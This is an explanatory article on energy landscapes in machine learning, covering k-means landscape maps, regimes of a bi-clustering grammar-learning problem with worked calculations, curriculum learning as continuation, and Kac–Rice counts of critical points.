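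Many minima in real data also differ only in how a few borderline points are assigned, and the barriers between them are low. Dicks and Wales found such low barriers throughout their maps of the Iris data and of 214 glass samples from six overlapping classes. Most minima lay in one broad funnel leading to the global minimum, but some groups of minima lay behind high barriers. The familiar trap appeared again when six centres had to cover the three Iris species, where these groups corresponded to different ways of dividing the centres among the species.

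A map can look more like a funnel even as escape from its remaining traps becomes slower. Adding up to four outliers to the Iris data and up to three to the glass data made the funnel more pronounced, since a smaller share of the minima lay behind high barriers, but it did not make the search easier. An outlier can have a cluster to itself or join a cluster of ordinary points, so each new outlier multiplies the kinds of solution a search may have to pass through. Dicks and Wales calculated how quickly a noisy search would get from the trapped groups to the global minimum. With six Iris clusters, the average rate was about 90 times lower with four outliers than with none.

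These maps look much smoother than the map of overlapping Gaussian clusters at c = 0.5, partly because the energy functions differ. K-means has no weights, shapes or prior, and its sharp ridges create many shallow minima that a mixture model can smooth away by dividing borderline points among clusters. The methods also differ, because Dicks and Wales look for the passes directly, while the Gaussian maps rely on a random walk, which Hill and colleagues found can greatly overestimate barriers. Some of the high barriers on the Gaussian maps may therefore be lower than they appear.

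Funnels are common in k-means problems but not universal. In *A Standardized Benchmark Set of Clustering Problem Instances for Comparing Black-Box Optimizers* (2025), repeated local searches always found the same solution on some problems and several different ones on others. *Improved seeding strategies for k-means and k-GMM* (2025) points out that where a funnel exists, the energy of the starting centres should not predict the energy of the result, because good and bad starts lead to similarly low minima. Restricting the clusters can remove the bad minima. *BalLOT* (2025) proves that if all clusters must have the same size, every local minimum of the energy, averaged over the noise in the data, is a global minimum. Under this rule, one centre cannot take all the points of two clusters.

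The number of clusters also affects the landscape. *Archetypal solution spaces for clustering gene expression datasets* (Wu, Dicks and Wales, 2023) maps k-means landscapes for gene activity data sets, each with 22 to 248 cancer samples and hundreds or thousands of genes. When the number of clusters matched the number of cancer types that doctors distinguish, the landscapes mostly had a single funnel. One set of leukaemia samples has two accepted classifications, into two types and into six. Its landscape had one funnel when k-means used two clusters, competing funnels at four and five, and largely one funnel again at six. A score for how far a landscape departs from a single funnel pointed to two and six clusters, while several standard measures gave no clear best number. The score might help researchers choose the number of clusters, but Wu and colleagues tested it on only one data set with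 two accepted classifications.

Even on a well-funnelled landscape, the lowest minimum may be a poor clustering. Dicks and Wales compared each minimum with the known classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random clustering. On the Iris data with three clusters, lower energy generally meant higher accuracy, up to an index of 0.73. On the glass data, the global minimum was never the most accurate solution, and with three outliers, energy and accuracy were unrelated. The mismatch was even clearer in 40 bladder cancer samples that Wu and colleagues mapped, where the global minimum had an index of 0.15 and a higher-energy minimum reached 0.67.

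## How did landscape maps sort a learning problem into regimes?

Pavlovskaia and colleagues divided a learning problem into regimes by changing the energy as well as the data. The problem was bi-clustering, or finding a block of rows and columns in a table that belong together. They varied the regularisation strength, which here sets how strongly the energy favours large blocks, and sorted the resulting maps into three groups.

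### Finding a block in a table

Ordinary clustering compares whole rows, while bi-clustering selects rows and columns at the same time, so it can find people who agree about only some films, or genes that behave alike under only some conditions. The survey *Biclustering data analysis* notes that a row can also belong to several blocks at once.

The definition of a coherent block depends on the application. Tu, Ouyang and colleagues describe two common types in *Exemplar-based Robust Coherent Biclustering*. In an additive block, each entry is the sum of a constant, a number for its row and a number for its column. In a multiplicative block, each entry is the product of these three numbers, so all the rows are proportional. For example, a block with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) is multiplicative because the second entry is twice the first in both rows.

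Multiplicative blocks arise when two independent choices produce each data point. Suppose a grammar rule combines one of ten adjectives with one of ten nouns, and a table counts how often each pair occurs. Each adjective then pairs with the nouns in the same proportions, apart from sampling noise. Pavlovskaia and colleagues used an abstract version of this model, with two factors of ten alternatives each. Some elements can belong to both factors, as "light" can be an adjective or a noun.

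The table lists all the elements along both sides, so it contains both the true block and its transpose, the same block with rows and columns exchanged. Either one counts as a correct answer. If the factors share elements, the two blocks overlap, and each entry in the overlap is the sum of the entries from both blocks.

### The energy of a block

A candidate answer consists of a set of rows A and a set of columns B. Its energy is

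E(A, B) = [s log s + Σ a log a − Σ r log r − Σ c log c] − α(2s − |A| − |B|)

where a stands for the entries of the block, r for its row totals, c for its column totals and s for the sum of all its entries. The numbers of rows and columns are |A| and |B|, and α is the regularisation strength.

The part in square brackets measures incoherence. It equals s times the mutual information between rows and columns, which is how much knowing an entry's row reduces uncertainty about its column. For the rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), the incoherence is 0. If the first row is (4, 2) instead, knowing the row helps predict the column, and the incoherence is 0.82 with natural logarithms.

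A block with a single entry is always perfectly coherent, and Tu and colleagues warn that a learner which optimises only coherence is likely to overfit by finding many tiny blocks. The α term prevents this by rewarding blocks that cover more data. Tu and colleagues also point out that adding a row of zeros to a multiplicative block does not make it less coherent. The small penalty for each row and column in the energy above keeps such rows out.

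This formula comes from grammar learning. Tu and Honavar (2008), in *Unsupervised learning of probabilistic context-free grammar using iterative biclustering*, looked for blocks in tables of neighbouring words and turned each block into grammar rules. At every step, their algorithm added the rules that most increased the posterior probability of the grammar.

In that setting, α sets how strongly the prior favors short grammars. *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, by Pavlovskaia, Zhu and Tu, uses a prior proportional to e^(−α × size). A new rule shortens the grammar each time one symbol replaces a pair, but each alternative the rule lists lengthens it. If a symbol in a combination counts as two units and a listed alternative counts as one, replacing a block of pairs shortens the grammar by 2s − |A| − |B| − 4 units. Apart from the constant, this is the size term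 in the bi-clustering energy.

### Three kinds of map

Pavlovskaia and colleagues varied the number of shared elements from 0 to 10 and the level of random background noise. They drew 1,000 data points from each model, built the table and mapped its landscape at several values of the strength α. On each map they marked the correct blocks, the empty block and the block that contains the whole table.

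In regime I the true model is easy to learn. The correct blocks are the lowest points, and the map has fewer than six local minima.

In regime II the prior is too strong, and the whole table is a dominating minimum, one so deep or broad that almost every search ends in it. At a large α, the reward for covering all the data outweighs the table's incoherence, so the whole table has lower energy than the true block.

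In regime III the prior is too weak, and the map has many minima at similar energies. Pavlovskaia explains in her thesis that these minima correspond to parts of the correct blocks. A search that ends in one of them has found an approximately correct answer, such as eight of the ten rows.

A difficulty map is a chart that marks the regime found at each combination of problem settings. Here the axes are the overlap and α. Pavlovskaia and colleagues drew one map without background noise and one with a noise level of 0.02. They call the three regimes easy, impossible and hard. "Impossible" applies to a particular α, since the same table may be easy to learn from at a smaller α.

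### Why a strong prior selects the whole table

An idealised calculation, which is not part of the published study, shows where the upper limit on α comes from. It assumes that all alternatives are equally likely, that the 1,000 data points fall evenly on the true block and its transposition, that there is no background noise, and that every count equals its expected value. It uses natural logarithms.

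With no shared elements, the table has 20 rows and 20 columns. Each correct block has 100 entries, each equal to 5, which add up to 500, and its incoherence is 0. Its size term is 2 × 500 − 10 − 10 = 980, so its energy is −980α.

The whole table has a total of 1,000 and a size term of 1,960. It is not coherent, because an entry's row determines which ten columns it can be in. This information is worth log 2, or 0.693, per data point, so the incoherence is 693. The whole table's energy is therefore 693 − 1,960α, which is lower than −980α when α exceeds 693/980, or about 0.71.

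Overlap lowers this limit. With two shared elements, the table shrinks to 18 by 18, and each of the four entries where the blocks overlap doubles to 10. This makes the true block slightly incoherent but the whole table much more coherent, because a shared element can occur with any partner. The same calculation gives these results.

| Overlap | Incoherence of true block | Size term of true block | Incoherence of whole table | Size term of whole table | Whole table is lower when α exceeds |
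|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 980 | 693 | 1,960 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 4 | 1,020 | 444 | 1,964 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 9 | 1,140 | 250 | 1,968 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 7 | 1,340 | 111 | 1,972 | 0.16 |

Sampling noise would raise each limit by about 0.04, because the whole table contains more of it than the true block does.

As α rises, the landscape's lowest point changes from right to wrong, but the landscape around it changes gradually. Suppose a search adds or removes one row or column at a time. At 40% overlap, the whole table becomes a local minimum at an α of about 0.22. It becomes lower than the true block at 0.29, but the true block remains a local minimum until about 0.36. Only above that can a search leave the true block without climbing. Between 0.29 and about 0.36, a search that starts close to the true block can still stop there, even though the lowest point is wrong. The same thing happened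 in the electric current example with a mistaken prior.

### Why a weak prior leaves fragments

The lower limit comes from sampling noise. Random data points never fill a block perfectly evenly, so even the true block looks slightly incoherent. For a block with m rows and n columns, this unevenness adds about (m − 1)(n − 1)/2 to the energy on average. With no overlap, it raises the true block's energy by about 40.5.

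Removing one of its ten rows reduces this to 36, a decrease of 4.5. But the row holds 50 data points, so removing it also adds (2 × 50 − 1)α, or 99α. When α is below 4.5/99, or about 0.045, the decrease is larger than the increase, so on average the true block is no longer the lowest point.

A search can also pick the noisiest row, which among ten rows typically contributes about 8 instead of 4.5. A real table may therefore start to lose rows at an α of about 0.08.

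Near the lower limit, blocks of very different shapes have almost the same average energy. At a larger α, the true block has a far lower average energy than its fragments.

| Block | Energy at α = 0.045 | Energy at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True block, 10 × 10 | −3.6 | −155.5 |
| Fragment, 5 × 5 | −2.8 | −40.0 |
| Single row of the true block, 1 × 10 | −4.0 | −17.8 |
| Empty block | 0 | 0 |

The true block contains about a million different fragments. At α = 0.045, the energies of fragments of the same shape vary by a few units due to chance. This is more than the differences between the averages in the table, so which fragment has the lowest energy depends on the sample. This matches the description of regime III. Slow search is not the only difficulty in that regime, because even a perfect search returns a fragment if its energy is lower than the true block's.

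More data should reduce the lower limit far more than the upper limit. With 10,000 data points, sampling noise still contributes about 4.5 per row, but each row now holds 500 points, so the lower limit falls from 0.045 to 0.0045. The upper limit with no overlap falls only from 0.71 to 0.69, because the incoherence of the whole table and the reward for its size both grow in proportion to the data. A prior that is too weak for a small sample can therefore be strong enough for a larger one, but more data does little to help when the prior is too strong.

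### What overlap and noise did to the maps

Pavlovskaia reports the same trend in the published maps, where the range of α in which the true model is easy to learn narrowed as the overlap grew. But the values in the maps and the calculation are not comparable. The maps cover strengths only up to about 0.24 and already include regime II, whereas the calculation puts that regime's boundary at 0.29 or higher for overlaps of up to 40%. The published formula does not state the base of its logarithms, and base 10 would divide every limit in the calculation by 2.3. Counting the data differently would also shift the limits.

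Above 50% overlap, Pavlovskaia found the blocks hard to learn at every α. The calculation leaves a range of α at 60% overlap in which the true block is lower than the whole table, but it also suggests one reason for the difficulty. The shared elements all have the same pattern of partners, so a block made of the shared rows and all the columns is also perfectly coherent. At α = 0.1, with average sampling noise included, the true block is lower than this rival by 28 at 20% overlap and by 9 at 40%. At 60% the difference is less than 1, so a learner has two quite different explanations of the data that are almost equally good.

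Background noise also narrowed the range of good strengths. This is plausible because stray counts outside the true blocks give the whole table more data to cover and make it more even, while those inside add to the incoherence of the right answer.

Another experiment used a table with three blocks, each with ten rows and ten columns, with 20% overlap between each pair and a noise level of 0.1. The landscape was in regime I at α = 0.10 and in regime II at α = 0.15. Pavlovskaia concludes that the choice of α becomes more delicate with more blocks. The experiment is weak evidence for this because she reports only two values of α, and the noise was also five times as high as on the noisy difficulty map, which could by itself explain the low boundary between the regimes.

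The paper and the thesis differ on some details of the main experiment. The noise level of the main set of maps is 0.00 in the paper and 0.02 in the thesis. The largest α is 0.24 in the paper and 0.22 in the thesis, and only 0.22 fits the steps of 0.04. The two works also label the difficulty maps in opposite order. If the thesis reprinted the two charts in their original order, the noisy and noiseless charts are mislabeled in one of the works, and the reported effect of noise depends on the thesis labels being correct. Pavlovskaia, Tu and Zhu's shorter version of the study, *Mapping the Energy Landscape of Non-convex Optimization Problems*, covers only Gaussian mixtures and picture templates, so it does not settle the matter.

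The paper and the thesis also differ on regime III, where the true model "may not be easily learned" according to the paper but "cannot be learned" according to the thesis. Both add that approximately correct solutions are possible. The calculation partly supports both descriptions. Slightly below the lower limit, the best answer may lack only a row or two, but at a much smaller α the reward for size is too weak to hold the block together.

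### Choosing the strength without knowing the answer

A difficulty map requires tables whose true block is known. Pavlovskaia suggests drawing one for a simplified problem and using it to choose α for the full problem, if the learner knows roughly how much overlap to expect. Researchers who work with real tables usually choose α from the data.

One way to choose a strength is to hide some entries and see which strength gives the best predictions of them. *Biconvex Biclustering* (2026) recommends hiding about 15% of the entries to choose one of its two strengths. It chooses the other with an extended Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes a model for both its errors and its complexity. *Sparse Convex Biclustering* (2026) cites the objection that hiding entries leaves less data to learn from. It instead runs the algorithm on pairs of random resamples of the data and favors strengths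 at which the two results agree.

Agreement across resamples would not by itself rule out regime II, because a strong enough prior makes the algorithm return the whole table every time. Checking for agreement is better at detecting regime III, where a new sample is likely to produce a different fragment.

Another approach avoids choosing a single strength. *HBIC* (2024) offers a score that, like the energy above, trades a block's uniformity against its size, although its α weights uniformity instead of size. As an alternative, it keeps every block that no other block beats on one measure without being worse on the other. In the idealised table, this rule would keep both the true block and the whole table if the measures were incoherence and the amount of data covered, because the true block is more coherent and the whole table covers more. The learner can then see both answers, but still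 has to choose between them.

A prior that is too strong or too weak causes trouble even when the energy has no bad local minima. *Convex Biclustering* (2014) fits a smoothed copy of the table, with a penalty for differences between rows and between columns. The energy is convex, so every search can reach its lowest point. With a penalty of zero, the smoothed copy is identical to the data and reveals no blocks. As the penalty grows, every entry approaches the average of the whole table, and again no blocks remain. An overly strong prior is therefore harmful even without non-convexity. In Pavlovskaia and colleagues' regime II, a learner that could check all trillion or so possible blocks would still wrongly choose the whole table.

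### Two failures on one chart

The regimes are useful because each has a different remedy. A learner in regime II should reduce α, and one in regime III should increase it or collect more data. But the boundaries are partly a matter of choice. Pavlovskaia and colleagues set the limit of six minima by hand, and the number of minima is a rough measure of difficulty. The two correct blocks and the empty block account for three minima, and the whole table may add a fourth. Two more small minima can then push a map out of regime I, even if almost no search would end in them.

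The classification also relies on the shape of the maps. Pavlovskaia and colleagues had proposed that difficulty maps could show the area under an algorithm's error-recall curve at each setting, but for bi-clustering they charted the three regimes instead and reported no success rates for any algorithm. Relying on shape calls for caution, because when they compared EM and k-means on Gaussian mixtures, EM did badly on the simpler-looking map.

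A more informative chart would show, for each setting, whether the true block has the lowest energy and how often a given algorithm reaches the lowest point. In Regime II, the true block does not have the lowest energy. In Regime III, a search may get trapped in one of the many minima above the true block, or one of the fragments may have lower energy than the true block. Both cases look like a crowded map, but a faster search would help only if the search is trapped.

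The tables were also small and artificial. Each had at most 20 rows and 20 columns, and contained only noise and the blocks the experimenters had put there. A table of gene activity can have thousands of rows and blocks of many shapes and sizes, so a single α may be too strong for some blocks and too weak for others. In the idealised calculation, a block that also had ten columns, but whose rows held five data points instead of 50, would start to lose rows at an α of about 0.5. That is above the strength at which the whole table scores best at 20% overlap in the original example. Tests on synthetic tables from generators such as *G-bic*, which was built for testing bi-clustering algorithms, could show whether the three regimes also appear in more varied data. Researchers have since drawn regime charts for neural networks, with different settings on the axes.

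## Does learning in stages start from an easier landscape?

Learning in stages can start from an easier landscape. In a small grammar-learning problem, energy landscape maps of the early stages had fewer minima than maps of the later ones. However, learning in stages can also help when the landscape has no bad minima to avoid, and in some recent tests with language models, the order of the examples made no difference.

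A curriculum is a training schedule that presents easy material first. The energy depends on the examples in use, so a curriculum changes the landscape during the search. In the bi-clustering experiments, by contrast, the landscape stayed fixed during each search.

### Smoothing and continuation

In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues proposed that a curriculum works like a continuation method. Such a method first minimises a heavily smoothed version of the energy, then gradually restores the detail while keeping the search at a local minimum as the landscape changes.

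The electric current example shows how this can help. With a regularisation strength of 0.75, its landscape had the right answer at 2 and a bad valley at −1.5. To smooth it, replace the energy at each point x by its average over a bell-shaped spread around x with standard deviation s. The slope becomes

x³ + (3s² − 3.25)x − 1.5

When s is 1, the only minimum is at 1.22, and a search that starts at −1.5 reaches it. As s shrinks to 0, the minimum moves to 2 and the search follows it. The bad valley reappears when s falls below about 0.51, but by then the search is on the other side of the ridge.

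Bengio and colleagues point out that continuation does not guarantee finding the global minimum. Smoothing favours broad valleys, so it can erase a deep but narrow one at the start, and the search may then settle elsewhere.

Their definition of a curriculum gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. The weights never fall and all reach 1 at the end, while the mix of examples becomes more varied. The definition doesn't require the early energy to be smoother, so the link to continuation is a hypothesis that needs testing. *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) later showed that a curriculum modifies the landscape, and that under mild conditions an ideal curriculum doesn't move the global minimum.

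Bengio and colleagues' evidence was indirect. They trained a network with three hidden layers to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easier shapes: squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network made the fewest errors when it spent 128 of at most 256 passes through the data on the easy shapes. A network that saw both sets of shapes from the beginning did worse, so the extra examples alone did not explain the gain. Bengio and colleagues inferred that the curriculum had led to a different local minimum, but they did not examine the landscape.

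### Learning rules one after another

A rival explanation comes from work on dependency grammars, which are sets of rules for which word depends on which. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. The learner has to work out the dependencies from the sentences alone. Spitkovsky, Alshawi and Jurafsky (2010), in *From Baby Steps to Leapfrog*, started with the shortest sentences and gradually added longer ones, using each grammar as the starting point for the next. Their method needed no specially chosen initial grammar and reached 39.4% accuracy on Wall Street Journal sentences, well above earlier published scores for the same model.

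Tu and Honavar (2011), in *On the Utility of Curricula in Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Grammars*, argued that a good curriculum lets the learner discover the rules a few at a time. In their ideal case, the sentences at each stage come from a partial grammar whose rules all reappear in the next one, and rules that share a left-hand side keep their relative probabilities. For example, if a symbol has three expansions with final probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the curriculum introduces them in that order, the target probabilities are (1, 0, 0), then (0.625, 0.375, 0), then (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The total absolute difference from the final target falls from 1.0 to 0.4 to 0.

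Tu and Honavar proved that the targets always approach the final grammar in this way, so each stage's target is a better starting point than the one before. The theorem does not show that a search starting from one target will reach the next.

They tested the idea on 500 artificial sentences generated by a grammar taken from the Wall Street Journal. All seven kinds of curriculum they tried gave more accurate parses than EM without a curriculum. Curricula built from the true grammar did significantly better than random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Ordering sentences by length did about as well, probably because it produced nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91).

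The success of the random curricula is harder to explain. Tu and Honavar suggest that with so few sentences, even a random split introduces the rules gradually. Smoothing may also have contributed. To keep the learner from overfitting the early stages, which could make a curriculum worse than none, they smoothed the grammar strongly at first and less later on. Gradually weakening a prior in this way is itself a kind of continuation, so the experiment does not clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

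### Maps of each stage

Pavlovskaia tested the smoothing hypothesis directly by mapping the landscape at every stage. She used a simplified English grammar with a few word classes, such as nouns and verbs. The model space has 14 dimensions for three classes and 34 for five.

Her method could not map the landscapes of continuous grammars with three or more classes. After 100,000 steps, the number of minima it had found was still growing steadily. Each step typically required more than 100 slope calculations, the computation for each calculation grew exponentially with sentence length, and the walk rejected about 90% of its proposals.

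She therefore restricted every probability to multiples of 0.1, so that each step on the grid moved 0.1 from one option to another. Several grid minima could lie in a single basin of the continuous landscape. To merge them, she ran a descent on the grid and then continued it with ordinary gradient descent in the continuous space. She estimated the barriers by ridge descent on the grid, then halved the spacing and repeated until the estimates settled. The resulting maps are approximations, since a walk on a coarse grid can miss narrow basins.

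One curriculum used a three-class grammar and 200 sentences. The first stage contained only one-word sentences, the second added two-word sentences, and so on up to seven words. The other curriculum went from one word class to five, with 200 new sentences at each stage. In both, the later landscapes were flatter and had more minima. From about the third stage on, the global minimum of one stage lay close to that of the next, so a learner that had solved one stage would start the next near its best solution.

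Hidden structure is a likely reason for the growing complexity. A one-word sentence has one possible parse, so nothing is hidden. If each word and all its direct and indirect dependents must form an unbroken stretch, a three-word sentence has 7 possible structures and a seven-word sentence has 3,876. The early stages of the length curriculum also contained fewer sentences, and small samples tended to add minima in the clustering maps, but the simplicity of short sentences apparently outweighed that effect.

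The length curriculum is the cleaner test of the smoothing hypothesis because its model space stays the same. The other curriculum enlarges the model space from 2 dimensions to 34, which could by itself add minima. *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* (2025), which tries to combine curricula with continuation, distinguishes curricula that change the model from those that change the order of the data.

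The word-class curriculum also fits Tu and Honavar's explanation. Pavlovskaia made each simpler grammar by removing the rarest class and rescaling the remaining probabilities, which preserves their ratios. Both explanations predict that successive global minima are close together, so the maps support a gradual path but don't show which explanation is right.

### The timed run

Pavlovskaia then tested whether the word-class curriculum helped a time-limited search. She divided 18,000 seconds among the five stages, giving each about twice as long as the one before.

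| Word classes | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 581 |
| 2 | 1,161 |
| 3 | 2,323 |
| 4 | 4,645 |
| 5 | 9,290 |

Each stage started from the result of the previous one. Over 1,000 runs, the search ended at or near the global minimum of the full grammar more often with the curriculum than without it. She does not say how much more often.

The thesis is inconsistent about the schedule. The text lists the times above, which increase because later stages need longer to converge, but the caption of the results chart calls the curriculum "exponentially decreasing". A decreasing schedule would give the one-class grammar more than half the time and the full grammar only 581 seconds. The increasing schedule is more plausible because the text lists the times and gives a reason for them. Under either schedule, the search used the reweighted random walk from the mapping, so the result may not carry over to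 EM, which Spitkovsky and colleagues and Tu and Honavar used.

### Benefits without bad minima

*Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall, 2018) proved that curricula can speed up learning even on convex landscapes, so their benefit is not limited to steering a search around bad minima. The paper defines an example's difficulty as its loss under the best possible model. For linear regression and a simple classifier, it showed that easier examples give faster convergence. Among equally difficult examples, those the current model gets most wrong are the most useful. Curricula are therefore compatible with the advice to concentrate on hard examples, if "hard" means hard for the current model.

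Learning can get faster without producing a better final model. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, studied a single-layer "student" network that learns from labels produced by a similar "teacher". Only half of the inputs affect the label. In easy examples the irrelevant inputs are zero, and in hard ones they vary at random. When the student used each example once and the other settings were well chosen, showing the easy examples first sped up learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. This ordering had no benefit when every input was relevant.

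The curriculum's benefit disappeared when the student trained to convergence at each stage. The student's energy was convex, so the last batch of data determined the final minimum wherever the search had started. Saglietti and colleagues restored an advantage by penalizing the student for moving away from the previous stage's solution. In a convex problem, a curriculum can improve the final result only if the learner retains something from the earlier stages.

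### Easy examples as a way off a plateau

Curricula can make a much larger difference when the difficulty is a plateau. In the parity problem, random strings give gradient descent almost no information until it has found the whole hidden subset. Strings that are almost all zeros are more helpful. If a string contains a single 1, its label is −1 exactly when the position of that 1 belongs to the subset, so gradient descent can learn each position separately.

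*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) tests this with 7 hidden positions among 100. In the easy strings, each bit had a 1% chance of being 1, and these strings made up about 1% of the data. Training on them first reduced the number of steps and examples the networks needed, although in one setting the number of examples fell only slightly. But a curriculum has to suit the target. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) describes a class of functions that networks provably cannot learn with some curricula of finitely many steps.

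Easy examples do not always have to come first. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a network follows an item through k pairs of shuffles of N items. One shuffle in each pair is part of the input, and the other is hidden and has to be learned. The paper proves that a learner using only averages over full-length chains needs a number of queries or samples that grows exponentially with k. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn the task by gradient descent from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with k when it trains on chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on.

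They proved the same kind of guarantee for a random mixture of all these lengths. Each layer of the network joins two chains from the layer below, and it receives almost no useful slope until that layer has learned to follow them. The network therefore learns the short chains first even when the data are mixed. In one experiment, a standard transformer failed to learn from chains of length 4 alone but succeeded with a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4.

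A similar plateau appears when language models learn to reason by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, and training favours the attempts that succeed. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 92% of cases, so training has no success to favour. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) notes that very easy problems also give little signal, because nearly every attempt earns the same reward.

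According to *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), training in stages reduces the number of samples needed if and only if the stages' combined difficulty is no greater, up to constants, than the difficulty of the final task for the original model. Suppose a solution has six steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. Getting a complete solution then takes about a million attempts, whereas mastering one step at a time might take about ten attempts per step, or 60 in all. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) also proves savings in data and computation for curricula that adapt to the model during training.

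### What recent experiments found

In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) separated the effect of order from the effect of seeing more easy examples. They used 12 artificial tasks with 33 ways of varying the difficulty, and trained most of the models from scratch. No schedule was best in every case. With a medium training budget, models trained on an even mixture of difficulties averaged 66.1% accuracy on the hardest level, while those moved gradually from easy to hard averaged 72.1%. Overall accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 79.7%.

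Training on a fixed mixture with the same total number of examples from each level did not match the gain on the hardest level. Reversing the order did worse on that level in 92 of 99 comparisons. Order therefore mattered in these tasks, but Shin and Alvarez-Melis found much weaker effects when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real data.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from starting with easy problems in pretrained language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained the models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, using both worked solutions and reinforcement learning. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, for example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3% before this training, 27% after reinforcement learning with the problems in random order, and 28% with easy problems first.

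Matching the problems more closely to the model may still help. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared models of increasing ability to find problems that mark the step from one level of competence to the next. Training on these problems in order from easier to harder outperformed the other strategies they tried.

The negative results do not contradict the theory of plateaus. The models in Mordig and colleagues' study could already solve some of the problems before training, and the random order included easy problems from the start. Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that such a mixture can be enough for a network to learn in stages without a prescribed order.

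## Can the boundaries between regimes be calculated?

For some learning problems with random data, researchers can calculate the boundaries between regimes without mapping any landscapes. They average over all the data sets the problem could produce and work out how much data or signal it takes for the misleading minima to disappear. Their main tool is the Kac–Rice formula, which goes back to work by Mark Kac and Stephen Rice in the 1940s. They use it to count critical points, which are the minima, maxima and saddles where the slope is zero.

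### Counting points of zero slope

The electric current example, with energy ¼(x² − 4)², has three critical points, because its slope x(x² − 4) is zero at −2, 0 and 2. Suppose we mark every x where the slope lies between −0.01 and 0.01, which gives three short intervals. The curvature, 3x² − 4, is 8 at the two minima and −4 at the ridge, so the slope changes twice as fast at the minima and the intervals there are half as long, 0.0025 against 0.005. Each interval's length times the size of the curvature is 0.02, the width of the slope window. Dividing by that width makes each critical point count as 1.

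For a very narrow window, Bonnaire and colleagues write this as

number of critical points = ∫ δ(E′(x)) |E″(x)| dx

where E′ is the slope, E″ is the curvature and δ picks out the points where the slope is zero. If the energy is random, averaging both sides gives the Kac–Rice formula:

average number = ∫ p(x) c(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of a zero slope at x, and c(x) is the average size of the curvature at x when the slope there is zero.

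For example, let x be an angle and let the energy be

E(x) = −r cos x + a cos 10x + b sin 10x

where a and b are random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. The first term is a signal that favours x = 0, and the other two are noise. With r = 0, the formula gives 20 critical points, half of them minima. The average falls to about 6 at r = 30 and 2.3 at r = 100. At r = 1,000 it is 2, and only a minimum near 0 and a maximum on the opposite side remain. This is a small case of trivialisation, the disappearance of all misleading local minima once there is enough data or signal.

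With d parameters, the curvature becomes a d × d matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The formula uses the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues. To count only minima, the average includes only points where every eigenvalue is positive.

In large problems the number of minima often grows or shrinks exponentially with d. The rate is called the complexity:

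Σ = limit of (1/d) log(average number), as d grows

A complexity of 0.01 means about 3 minima for 100 parameters and about 10⁴³ for 10,000. If the complexity is −0.01, the average number of minima for 10,000 parameters is about 10⁻⁴³. Because the number of minima in a landscape is a whole number, an average this small means that almost every data set produces none.

A positive complexity is weaker evidence. If one data set in a million produces a billion minima and the others produce none, the average is 1,000, although a learner's data set will almost certainly have none. Averaging the logarithm of the number of minima would be a better guide to typical data, but Bonnaire and colleagues note that it is much harder to compute.

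### A signal in a matrix and a tensor

The spiked matrix-tensor model extends the earlier problem of recovering a hidden list of N numbers from a noisy table of their pairwise products. The learner also gets a noisy three-way table, or tensor, with the product of every three numbers. The overlap m between a guess and the hidden list is 1 for a perfect guess and 0 for an uninformative one. Apart from the noise and constants, the energy is

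−m²/(2Δ₂) − m³/(3Δ₃)

where Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the variances of the noise in the matrix and the tensor. The tensor can add exponentially many minima to the two that the matrix gives alone.

In *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019), Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, from a random starting point on this landscape. They fixed Δ₃ at 1 and varied the strength of the matrix signal, 1/Δ₂.

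| 1/Δ₂ | Uninformative minima | Result of gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | many | gets stuck |
| 1.9 | many | gets stuck |
| 2.3 | many | finds the signal |
| 2.7 | none | finds the signal |

At 2.3, gradient flow surprisingly succeeds even though exponentially many bad minima remain. The energy first levelled off near the value at which the failed runs had stopped, then fell again to the global minimum.

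### One eigenvalue splits off

The reason is an effect in random matrices called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Bonnaire and colleagues derive it by gradually adding noise to a signal. At the start, the matrix contains only the signal, so one eigenvalue equals the signal strength ρ and all the others are 0. As the variance t of the noise grows from 0 to 1, the other eigenvalues spread out between −2√t and 2√t. They also push the signal's eigenvalue up to ρ + t/ρ.

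The edge of the noise reaches the signal when 2√t = ρ + t/ρ, which happens at t = ρ². If ρ is 0.5, this happens when a quarter of the noise variance has been added, and the signal is lost among the noise eigenvalues. If ρ is above 1, the edge does not reach the signal by t = 1. One eigenvalue then remains separate from the rest at ρ + 1/ρ, and its eigenvector has a correlation of √(1 − 1/ρ²) with the hidden list. This correlation rises from zero at ρ = 1 to 0.42 at ρ = 1.1.

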